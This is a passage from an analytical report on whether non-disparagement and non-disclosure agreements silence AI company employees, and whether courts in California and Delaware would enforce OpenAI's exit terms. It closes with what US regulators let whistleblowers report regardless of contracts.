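Someone who refused to sign Meta's agreement would have lost severance pay but kept any vested shares. Skype could take vested shares but did not try to restrict what departing employees said, and SpaceX's reported rules did not require a promise of silence. OpenAI combined power over vested equity with a lifelong, secret promise by departing employees not to criticise the company.

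OpenAI could also have acted far more quietly than Meta, which had to hire lawyers, persuade an arbitrator and accept publicity that helped sell the book. If OpenAI had cancelled a former employee's units, that person would have been the only outsider sure to notice.

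## Do these agreements keep people quiet?

Silence is hard to measure, because an employee who stays quiet leaves no record of what she would have said. Economists have partly got round this by studying what workers wrote before and after American states limited NDAs, and found that workers said more once the limits took effect. The evidence from AI companies is much weaker, and some of it suggests that fear of dismissal matters at least as much as the contracts.

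### When states limited NDAs

From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers out of five stars and list the good and bad points.

The #MeToo movement was encouraging workers across the country to speak up about harassment, so economists measure the effect of California's law by subtracting the change in reviews in states that passed no such law from the change in California. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 reviews mention harassment at first, and the figure rises to 130 in California and 105 in the other states. The law then accounts for about 25 of California's 30 extra mentions. Sockin and colleagues also compared industries and found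 that the laws had more effect where NDAs were more common.

The data covered millions of reviews, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, Sojourner's employer. The average rating fell by about 6%, enough to take a 3.5-star company down to 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros", so they weren't simply writing longer reviews. They also revealed more about themselves, probably because they were less afraid of retaliation. Ratings fell mainly at companies that were already poorly rated, which suggests that NDAs had been hiding real problems.

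An earlier draft (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) found that work-related complaints to federal agencies also rose, so the effect was not confined to one website.

These averages include reviewers who had never signed an NDA, so the effect on signers was probably larger. If half of reviewers had signed, and the laws didn't affect the rest, a 24% average rise would mean a rise of about 48% among signers.

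The main weakness is that, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, which could have encouraged people to speak even if their NDAs had stayed the same. The comparison between industries helps, because the new protection covered workers with and without NDAs. But employers in industries that use a lot of NDAs may also retaliate more.

Two other studies support the finding. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examined press coverage after states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct. Companies in those states received more coverage than companies elsewhere, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and the coverage was more negative. The increase came mostly at large employers that journalists already followed closely. This is closer to the situation of an AI researcher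 who wants to talk to a reporter.

Worsening workplaces are unlikely to explain the harsher reviews. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. However, all three studies rely on similar state laws, so anything else that changed in those states at the same time could have distorted the results of all three.

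These findings apply only imperfectly to AI companies. The laws protected only speech about unlawful conduct, which leaves out many AI safety concerns. Most Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous, and probably few had millions of dollars of equity at stake. The studies show that contracts can silence ordinary workers, but they do not measure the added effect of threatening someone's equity.

### Do people obey terms that a court would not enforce?

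Most private employers in the United States now use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute. Estimates of the share of American workers who have signed an NDA range from about a third to 57%. Researchers know much less about how many have signed non-disparagement clauses.

A clause can affect people who would win in court, because most of them don't know they would win. The best evidence concerns non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival. Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare states that enforce these clauses with states that don't. In both groups of states, workers who had signed one were less likely to change jobs. Even where the clause was unenforceable, they often gave it as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. People who sign non-competes may differ from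 other workers, which could explain part of the link, but the reasons they gave suggest that the clause did affect them.

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. It found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

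Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, quote an anonymous survey answer from an AI employee who knew of no official channel for reporting concerns to the government and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". Most NDAs make an exception for reports to regulators, so this belief may well have been wrong, but it could still keep the person from making a report.

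### What AI staff say in surveys

That answer came from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that advises staff at leading AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the method and early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI collected no names. It sent a separate link for each company through its own network, then publicly asked for responses.

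About 55% of respondents were unaware of the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious, and none had much confidence that a government would understand their concern or act on it.

AIWI's network probably includes many people who already worry about safety, so these percentages may not represent AI staff in general. Wilson and colleagues published answers from the survey without saying how many people took part. A unanimous result is more likely in a small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The reasons people gave are more useful. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* cites another insider who said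 that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable.

AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes small questions that only an insider could answer, to catch impostors without asking for names. The organisers promise to collect no metadata but also plan to check how people move through the questions, and this inconsistency could put off a nervous employee.

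*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity or vesting. The survey combined safety concerns with worries about a product's accuracy or capability, and people who have held back may be more willing to answer such questions, so 82% is probably too high for safety alone.

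An NDA does not normally stop an employee from raising a problem with colleagues who already work on it, and a non-disparagement clause mainly restricts what employees say to outsiders. If many people stay quiet even in meetings, the contracts can't be the only cause. Unvested equity can still be part of the reason.

### Before and after OpenAI's release

OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses looks like a natural experiment. If the clauses had been keeping former staff quiet, more of them should have spoken out afterwards.

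Some did speak publicly. Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risks with the public. Seven of the signatories are publicly known, according to AIWI. Five of those had worked at OpenAI, including William Saunders, who testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Twelve former employees filed their court brief the following April.

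*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within days of each other in February 2026. By October, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026).

But insiders had also spoken before the release. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on the worries of staff at leading AI companies. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities on X in mid-May, days before the company released anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo had never signed the exit papers, so the release did not free him to sign the letter.

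The letter doesn't fit well with the idea that the clauses were the main thing keeping employees quiet. Two of its seven named signatories came from Google DeepMind, which OpenAI's memo did not affect. Six others signed anonymously, so they still feared something. The signatories also complained about confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI had left in place.

At most four of the known signatories could have been newly free to speak. AIWI repeats an estimate from an online forum that the clauses had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees, so four would be less than 1% of them. Other former employees may have talked to friends, journalists or regulators without being named, and some probably had nothing critical to say.

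The timing fits the view that the release encouraged people to speak, but other events around then could have produced the letter without it. The scandal over the exit papers angered former staff and gave journalists a reason to call them, and two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had just resigned. AI companies also employ far more people now than in 2024, so there would be more critics even if their share of staff hadn't changed.

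Many insiders still prefer to stay anonymous. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which AI insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, six of them at OpenAI. Even this can feel risky. One of the 16 cases concerned a report that OpenAI's security team had given a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked information.

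### Fear of dismissal

Three disputes in 2026 gave AI staff reasons to worry about their jobs, whatever they had signed.

In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that the firing came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

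In June a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court. In his complaint, which gives only his side, he claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

OpenAI then fired three safety researchers at the start of October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond their job mandates. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator. Mikita Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and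 reported it within minutes. The fullest summary of the dispute is an opinion piece by Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. It strongly favours the researchers, and Koch's organisation exists to support people like them.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right in any of these disputes, and most colleagues are in much the same position. A colleague who sees someone object to a launch and leave within weeks may reasonably think punishment is more likely than she did before, even if the company had a good reason to act. Speaking up then seems riskier to her, though her contract hasn't changed.

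The October dispute also shows why fear of dismissal is hard to separate from fear of an NDA. An NDA helps define what counts as mishandling information, so a company can enforce it by firing someone, without going to court. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* makes the related point that OpenAI's internal reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

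### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind in California, also opposed the Pentagon contract that Sofia Liguori protested against. He spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from signing it without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He resigned after Google signed, and that summer he published a long account of the campaign, which named the executives he thought had let him down.

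Turner describes how many of his colleagues were willing to act, and how publicly. About 250 employees signed an internal petition within a day or two, and more than 600 signed a later letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI contracts. But only 18 people from DeepMind, eight of them recruited by Turner, signed a public court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. He knew of just one other person who left over the contract.

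The drop from 250 to 18 suggests that many people who agreed with him did not want to say so in public, though other differences between the petition and the brief may explain part of it. Turner says the brief came together at short notice. It also asked people to support a competitor in court, while the petition asked one of their own executives for help.

Contracts do not seem to explain much of the caution Turner met. He also asked several prominent academics to speak out, and most did not make the statements he wanted, although they had no Google job to lose. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration was part of the reason. Inside Google, senior managers kept telling him that the company's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign, and people who believed them had little reason to protest.

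Google disagreed with Turner on the substance. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed, even though Google had removed its explicit bans on weapons and surveillance work from them in 2025. Google responded to a separate complaint about its sales to immigration agencies by saying that the agencies used ordinary commercial cloud services.

Turner did hold some things back. He didn't publish the whole petition, because he had told signatories that it was not public, and he kept most of his lunch conversation with Google's chief scientist private. He also avoided journalists throughout the campaign, partly out of fairness to the people he was trying to persuade. He kept quiet because of tactics and promises to colleagues, but an outsider counting public statements could easily have blamed an NDA.

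### Careers, visas and belief in the company

Career damage from speaking out can outlast a contract. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that speaking out harmed the career prospects of 43–57% of the whistleblowers it covered. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed, according to AIWI. The risk is probably smaller for a well-known AI researcher. Turner was out of work when he published his account, but he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

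A study of whistleblowers can also reveal little about people who stay silent. Everyone in these 30 cases eventually spoke, usually for moral reasons, and became well known for it. The sample does not include people who gave up after a manager's warning or decided that the money mattered more.

Foreign staff have a further reason to be careful about speaking out. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. AI companies hire heavily from abroad, so this could affect many employees, but there is little direct evidence of how often it keeps them quiet.

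Loyalty is harder to distinguish from pressure. A researcher may stay quiet because she likes her colleagues, or because she thinks a safety-minded company will do more good if it isn't in a public dispute with its staff. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research suggesting that workplace culture stops engineers from acting on the risks they see. The researchers plan to test this in a larger survey.

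Some silence is also justified. A researcher who finds that a model can help build a weapon has a good reason not to publish the method, with or without an NDA. Other employees are unsure whether they have found a real danger, as about half of AIWI's respondents might be, and some think their company is doing a good job.

### How researchers could separate the causes

The state-law studies can isolate the effect of a change in contracts fairly well, but not for AI staff specifically. Surveys and personal accounts include them but mostly record several fears together. For example, an employee who says she is afraid of losing her equity could mean a clawback of vested shares, exclusion from a tender offer, or the ordinary loss of unvested shares when a company fires her.

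Google may soon make a better test possible by amending the lifelong non-disparagement clauses in DeepMind's older British contracts. Researchers could then compare how many London staff criticised the company publicly before and after the change. DeepMind's employees in California could serve as a comparison group if their own terms stayed the same. Both groups would read the same news about Google and own shares in the same company, so a rise in London alone would suggest that the clause had been keeping staff quiet. But there are only a handful of public critics in a typical year, so one or two resignations could decide the result.

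## Would a court enforce them?

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms, and one is unlikely to now that the company has dropped its standard non-disparagement clause and released most of the people who signed it. A former employee who had signed would have had a good chance of getting out of her promise not to disparage the company, mainly because OpenAI gave her nothing new in exchange. Someone who refused to sign any release would have had a weaker claim to her equity units. Either result could have depended on whether California or Delaware law applied. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, while Delaware's courts let companies attach harsh conditions to equity.

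### What did she get for her promise?

A new promise to a company normally isn't binding if all the company gives in return is something it already owes. California's Civil Code includes this rule in its definition of consideration, which excludes benefits a person is already entitled to. If an employer holds back last month's salary until a worker promises never to criticise the company, the worker can take the money and ignore the promise.

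OpenAI's release offered a departing employee only the right to keep her vested units. She would argue that they became hers when they vested, like her salary. OpenAI would answer that it had granted them on condition that she sign a release when she left, so she had never owned them outright. On that view, the company gave its consideration years earlier, when it made the grant.

Delaware rulings offer some support to both sides. In *Chertok v. OnSolve*, a company that had bought another for $250 million refused to pay one stockholder for his shares until he signed a broad release. Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Conditioning Merger Consideration on Execution* (2026) reports that Delaware's business court found this a breach of the acquired company's charter. According to Sidley's *Delaware Court of Chancery Draws a Line on Release Conditions in M&A* (2026), earlier Delaware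 rulings require a buyer who wants such a release to give the stockholder something separate for it. The buyer eventually conceded the point, so the case added little to existing law.

Brad Ainslie lost on a similar point. He left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2011, and its partnership agreement let it demand a release before paying a departing partner. Ainslie refused to sign because he was in a lawsuit with the firm's Hong Kong affiliate. In 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery let the firm withhold his first payment, noting that he had offered no legal support for his position (*Ainslie, Brad, et al. v. Cantor Fitzgerald LP*). He didn't appeal that point.

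The important difference is that Ainslie had accepted the release condition when he joined, while the OnSolve stockholder had never agreed to one. OpenAI's employees had also accepted a condition in their grant papers, so in Delaware an employee who refused to sign even a plain waiver of claims would probably have lost her units.

OpenAI could have fixed the problem by offering her a little in return. Courts rarely ask whether consideration is generous, so $5,000 of severance might have been enough, and so might a promise by the company not to criticise her. The mutual clauses that OpenAI excluded from its 2024 amnesty included such a promise, which made them among the easiest to enforce. Anthropic and Meta paid severance for their clauses. At Google DeepMind, staff accepted the clause when they joined, so the job itself could serve as consideration.

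California also has a special rule that a written release can end an obligation even if the person giving it receives nothing. An employee's waiver of her legal claims might therefore be enforceable even if her promise of silence is not. But the rule also helps former staff, because OpenAI's written message releasing them from non-disparagement probably binds the company even though they paid nothing.

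### Does a "general release" include silence?

A general release normally covers only legal claims. To justify adding a lifelong ban on criticism, OpenAI would have had to rely on the rule that the release must be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

That wording probably doesn't go far enough. It lets the company choose the text of a release, but the document still has to be a release. Otherwise OpenAI could have required departing employees to give up half their units to keep the rest. Courts also generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith.

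Cantor's agreement used almost the same phrase, but then described a release "from all claims against the Partnership". Ainslie objected to signing during a lawsuit, and the judge did not have to decide whether the firm could have added a promise of silence.

A more recent Delaware case suggests that judges will narrowly interpret a company's power to cancel equity. William Blodgett helped to build an affordable housing business and secretly sent its confidential information to potential backers of a new venture. The company fired him and said it had cancelled all his equity. Laster (2026), in *Fairstead Capital Management LLC v. William Blodgett*, ruled that Blodgett's employment agreement allowed the company to cancel his interests in pending deals but not in others, and that the contracts of the companies that had issued the equity gave them no separate power to cancel it. Blodgett kept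 part of his equity even though he had misused company secrets.

California's Civil Code similarly requires courts to interpret a condition that causes a forfeiture strictly against the party it benefits. An OpenAI employee's safest course would have been to send the company a signed, plain waiver of claims within the 60 days. OpenAI could have rejected it, but would then have had to explain why a release of every claim was unacceptable.

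For someone who signed the full document, the answer again depends on consideration. If she had originally promised only to waive claims, the ban on criticism was a new promise, and OpenAI gave her nothing in return for it.

### Deadlines, pressure and secrecy

A court can refuse to enforce a contract so unfair that it is "unconscionable." California judges ask whether one side used surprise or unequal power to get the agreement, and whether the terms are too one-sided. They must find both to some degree, but strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other.

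OpenAI's documents gave a former employee several grounds for a legal challenge. She learned of the ban on criticism only when she left, and had a week to decide whether to sign. The ban was permanent and one-sided, and she had to keep its terms secret.

Her position would have counted against her, because judges are less protective of well-paid professionals who can afford advice, and she stated in the release that she was signing voluntarily. One colleague did hire a lawyer, but OpenAI responded only by replacing one threat with another. Delaware courts are particularly strict with people they consider sophisticated. The state's highest court held Cantor's partners to their terms even though they had signed identical forms with no chance to negotiate.

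Economic duress may fit the facts better, since it covers threats that leave a person no reasonable choice. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a California appeal court let an excavation company out of a release on this ground. A developer that knew the company was in financial trouble had refused to pay the full bill and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a smaller sum. OpenAI's threat to cancel $2 million of earned equity looks similar, but an employee with savings and a new job would find it harder to show that she had no reasonable choice.

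Courts often strike out an unfair clause and enforce the rest of the document, so even if she wins, she might regain her right to criticise the company but not her claim to an unpaid bonus.

### Would public policy protect a warning?

Judges can refuse to enforce a promise that harms the public, even if both sides agreed to it freely. They generally do so only when the public interest in not enforcing it clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it.

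Courts are most likely to refuse to enforce a promise of silence when it would hide a crime or keep information from a regulator. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court also protected a warning to a private party. A surveying company discovered that a client's oil well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour, despite having promised confidentiality. The court refused to hold the company liable. The ruling is encouraging for a researcher who wants to warn people outside government, but the client's well was taking someone else's oil, whereas an AI company that cuts a safety test short may have broken no law. No settled rule makes a promise of silence void simply because the secret is dangerous.

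Some legal scholars would go further. In *Promises of Silence* (1998), Alan Garfield argued that courts should refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement when the public's interest in the information outweighs the interest in keeping the promise. In *Hushing Contracts* (2019), David Hoffman and Erik Lampmann made a related argument about agreements that conceal sexual misconduct, pointing out that they harm people who never signed them. Secrecy about a dangerous AI model could affect far more outsiders than secrecy about one manager's misconduct.

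*Semi-Confidential Settlements in Civil, Criminal, and Sexual Assault Cases* (2018), by Saul Levmore and Frank Fagan, defends some payments for silence. If a victim can sell her silence, the wrongdoer may have to pay her more, which can discourage wrongdoing. This is a reasonable argument for settlements in which a company pays heavily for secrecy, but it gives little support to OpenAI's agreements, because OpenAI paid nothing extra for silence.

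A judge could also enforce only part of the agreement, letting an employee publish an accurate warning about a serious danger but holding her to her promise not to insult executives. Publishing confidential documents would be harder to defend. A court would have much less reason to excuse her for publishing a model's design if she could have given the warning without it.

### What California's statutes cover

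California Government Code § 12964.5, extended after the Pinterest case, is the closest the state comes to a law on exit agreements. It bars any term in an exit agreement that stops a person from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause that restricts what she can disclose about workplace conditions must also state that she has this right. The company must tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so.

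OpenAI's seven-day deadline would have satisfied that last rule in a normal week, but a public holiday would have left only four business days. The extension of the section came too late for some people. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that before then it covered promises an employer demanded in return for a job, a raise or a bonus, and OpenAI's equity condition dated from 2019.

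The section doesn't protect warnings about lawful decisions, even reckless ones. It also allows general releases, secrecy about the severance amount, and protection of confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts.

Section 232.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from making silence about working conditions a condition of employment and from punishing staff who discuss them. A safety tester could probably describe the hours she worked before a launch, and perhaps the pressure to approve the results. But the danger a model poses to the public isn't obviously a working condition, and the section doesn't permit the disclosure of trade secrets. Because it deals with conditions of employment, it also may not apply to a promise someone makes when leaving the company.

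Another part of the California Labor Code, section 206.5, could have done OpenAI more damage. It bars employers from requiring workers to release a claim to wages before those wages are paid. A release that breaks this rule is void, and requiring one is a crime. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, warns that holding back a bonus or other deferred pay to gain leverage over a departing employee "can backfire". The rule applies only to wages that are clearly due. In *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix, Inc* (2009), the California Court of Appeal upheld releases that restaurant workers had signed because the company disputed in good faith whether it owed them anything more.

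Whether section 206.5 covers equity depends on whether vested units count as wages. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter had chosen to take 5% of his pay as restricted stock at a reduced price. He resigned in March 1996, before the stock vested, and lost both the stock and the pay he had used to buy it. He sued, and the court ruled for Citigroup because he had left before he earned the stock.

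The court's reasoning helps employees with vested equity more than the result suggests. *Compensation Used to Purchase Forfeited Restricted Stock Not Deemed Earned Unpaid Wages* says the court interpreted "wages" broadly, to include more than money. Littler (2009) explains that the court treated Schachter's wages as having two parts, cash and restricted stock. An OpenAI employee could argue that working until her units vested was all she had to do to earn them. But the court also emphasised that pay depends on the contract, so OpenAI could reply that the release was one more condition she had to meet.

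Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession or trade. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the state's highest court applied it to a company that ended a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. A Californian AI company would therefore struggle to take vested equity from someone for joining a rival. But the section protects work, and most criticism isn't work. Someone who left to become a journalist or an independent evaluator of AI models might argue that criticising AI companies was now her trade, but that would be a new use of the law.

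### Delaware's argument for the company

Six partners left Cantor Fitzgerald in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. The firm withheld deferred payments ranging from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million per partner. A lower court compared the rule allowing this to a non-compete clause and found it unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024).

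The court treated not competing as a condition the partners had to meet before the firm owed them the money. The firm was not punishing them for breaking a promise, so the rules against contractual penalties did not apply. The court also thought this forfeiture much milder than a non-compete, which can stop a person from earning a living. A partner could work wherever he liked and decide whether the new job was worth the lost money. Lawyers call this reasoning the employee choice doctrine. Delaware also has a strong tradition of holding people to their contracts, and its partnership statute calls for giving partnership agreements "maximum effect".

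OpenAI could have argued the same thing, since its employees were free to criticise it from the day they left if they were willing to give up their units, as Daniel Kokotajlo was. Employees held their units through limited liability companies, and Delaware's statute on such companies, like its partnership statute, permits penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary contract could not include.

Less than a year later, the same court extended the doctrine to ordinary stock awards in the LKQ case. Seitz reasoned that companies would offer employees fewer benefits if courts didn't respect the conditions attached to them. Ogletree Deakins reports that a federal appeals court then sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Robert Rutledge had broken the terms, without any review of whether they were reasonable.

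Both cases were about competition, and a court might treat silence differently. The court was reassured that Cantor's rule didn't deprive the public of anyone's services. A rival can hire another broker when one stays away to protect his payments, but if the only three people who know about a failed safety test stay quiet to protect their units, nobody else can disclose it.

Cantor's partners also knew what they were choosing. One testified that "everyone knows" a partner who joins a competitor may have to forfeit his money, and the firm's documents suggested that it withheld payments from about 40% of former partners. OpenAI's employees typically learned of the ban on criticism when they resigned, so they couldn't consider it before accepting the job. The doctrine also normally applies only to people who leave by choice, while OpenAI's condition also covered people it dismissed.

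An employee would probably not help her case by arguing that Cantor withheld an extra benefit, while her units were most of her pay. The partners in Cantor lost even though the lower court had found that the amounts at stake reflected their own capital and the compensation they had earned.

Cantor's agreement let the firm withhold money from a former partner who made disparaging comments about it to the media. The Delaware Supreme Court did not rule on that term because it decided the case on competition alone. It left exceptions for unconscionable terms, bad faith and "other extraordinary circumstances", and repeated that contracts which harm the public are void. A former employee with an urgent warning would try to use the rule on public harm.

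### The Delaware rulings of 2026

Two decisions in February 2026, a week apart, made the line between a condition and a promise more important.

The first case helped companies. North American Fire Ultimate Holdings fired a man named Doorly for cause, which automatically cancelled his equity, and then sued him for breaking the restrictions in the equity agreement. The lower court thought the restrictions no longer bound him, because the equity was all he had received for them and it was gone. *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (Micheletti, Parker and West, 2026) reports that the state's highest court disagreed. Courts assess consideration, the value exchanged for a promise, as of the time of signing, as Troutman (2026) explains, so a later forfeiture doesn't undo the contract.

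A company could apparently use this ruling to cancel a critic's equity and still enforce her promise to stay silent. The ruling fits promises made in return for a new grant much better than it fits OpenAI's release, which offered units the employee already had. Troutman adds that the equity must have had real value when the contract was made. OpenAI had reported a tax value of $0 for its new units, but a chance to share in a fast-growing company's profits was plainly worth something.

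The second ruling, *Fortiline v. McCall*, helped employees. A company claimed damages from a man who had allegedly set up a competing business and taken half the company's workforce (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). The court held that judges must check whether restrictive covenants are reasonable even when the employer asks only for money (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That Unreasonable Restrictive Covenants Are Not Enforceable*, 2026).

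Delaware courts are therefore stricter with a company that sues for damages than with one that refuses to pay a conditional benefit. This gives employers a good reason to write restrictions as conditions on equity.

The 60-day rule in OpenAI's holding company contract looks like a true condition, but the release also listed recovery of equity among the company's remedies if a former employee broke her promises, which looks more like a penalty. She could argue that a court should review that part for reasonableness. The argument might fail, because LKQ's stock terms also mixed promises with forfeiture and the court did not object to that.

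### Whose law, and who decides?

Rutledge's case shows how much the choice of law can matter. The courts threw out his separate non-compete, which was under Illinois law, as too broad. His stock agreements contained similar restrictions but were under Delaware law, so LKQ could still pursue him for years of stock proceeds over the same job change.

In a dispute over OpenAI's units, the company would probably have wanted Delaware law and the employee California law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) lists the terms California won't accept, including agreements to decide disputes outside the state under another state's law. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employee who lives and works in California can cancel such a term if her employer made it a condition of her job, unless her own lawyer negotiated it. The section may not cover an exit agreement, since by then she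 no longer has a job that could depend on signing.

Courts outside California don't always apply the law the company chose either. Delaware judges have increasingly examined the law of other states with an interest in the dispute, even when a contract specifies Delaware's, according to the National Law Review. But in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court applied New York law to an IBM employee in California who had lost his stock option profits by joining a competitor. It also held that the options weren't wages under California law. *Schachter* has weakened the holding on wages, though that case didn't involve options.

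OpenAI's release sent disputes to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, who might have made the final decision on these questions. If an employee argues that a whole contract is invalid, federal law usually leaves that question to the arbitrator, provided the arbitration clause itself is valid. Even if the arbitrator gets the law wrong, courts rarely overturn the award. An arbitrator's findings can also decide later lawsuits, as they did for Blodgett.

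California requires employment arbitration to meet basic standards of fairness, including a neutral arbitrator and a written decision. OpenAI's rule that the loser pays the winner's lawyers might not have met those standards. But a win for one former employee would have done little for the others, because arbitration awards don't bind arbitrators in other people's cases, and hundreds of people with the same contract might never have heard about her win.

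### What could each side win?

Delaware courts have been suspicious of contract terms that fix damages in advance, which a company may hope to use to avoid proving its losses when it sues a critic. The lower court in Ainslie's case discussed an accounting firm that claimed a full year's fees for every client who followed a former employee. Judges would enforce such a term only to the extent that the employee's own conduct had caused the loss. The Delaware Supreme Court later said these cases were a poor guide to forfeiture, but didn't overrule them. Meta's claim for $50,000 for each critical remark could face a similar objection in California, because the sum doesn't depend on how many people hear the remark.

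The company could instead ask for an injunction, an order to stop speaking. American judges are very reluctant to ban speech in advance, though less so when the speaker has agreed to the restriction. Meta got its order against Sarah Wynn-Williams from an arbitrator. In Cantor, the Delaware Supreme Court tolerated forfeiture partly because a company can't use it to get an injunction, so a company that relies on the case must accept that a former employee may choose to speak and give up the money.

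If a company wrongly cancelled an employee's units, she could claim their value plus interest. The stockholder in the OnSolve case won only what the merger agreement gave him, and he got only simple interest because he had waited years to press his claim. On $2 million of units, three years of simple interest at an illustrative 8% would come to $480,000. However, courts usually measure damages as of the date of the breach. If the units had since tripled to $6 million, she would receive $2.48 million, about $3.5 million less than the units would be worth. She would do better to ask for the units back.

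A former employee who signed and kept her units has no financial loss to claim for. She can ask for a ruling that the clause doesn't bind her, as Wynn-Williams is doing with Meta, or she can speak and wait to see whether the company acts.

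## What can employees tell US regulators whatever they have signed?

An American employee can report a suspected securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whatever her contracts say, and a company that tries to stop her breaks federal law. She can also give trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime, and most employees without management duties may discuss their working conditions. These rights don't depend on what the company paid for her promise to stay silent or which state's contract law applies. But they mostly protect reports of lawbreaking to officials, so they give little protection to someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model.

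### The SEC's ban on blocking reports

In 2010 Congress created a programme that pays people for reporting securities violations. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011, to stop companies from using contracts to block those reports. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing an NDA against such a report, or threatening to. The only exception is for certain information connected with giving a client legal advice.

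The rule covers private companies because it applies to any "person". Private companies can also break securities law. A company that lies about its business to investors who buy its shares, or to staff who receive them, may be committing fraud.

Some safety concerns fall under the rule for this reason. Suppose an AI company tells investors that it tests every model for six weeks, and a researcher knows that the latest one was tested for only one week. If the claim mattered to investors, she may have found a securities violation, and she can send the SEC her evidence despite her NDA. She doesn't have to be certain, since the rule covers "possible" violations. If the company never made the claim, the short test is not a securities matter.

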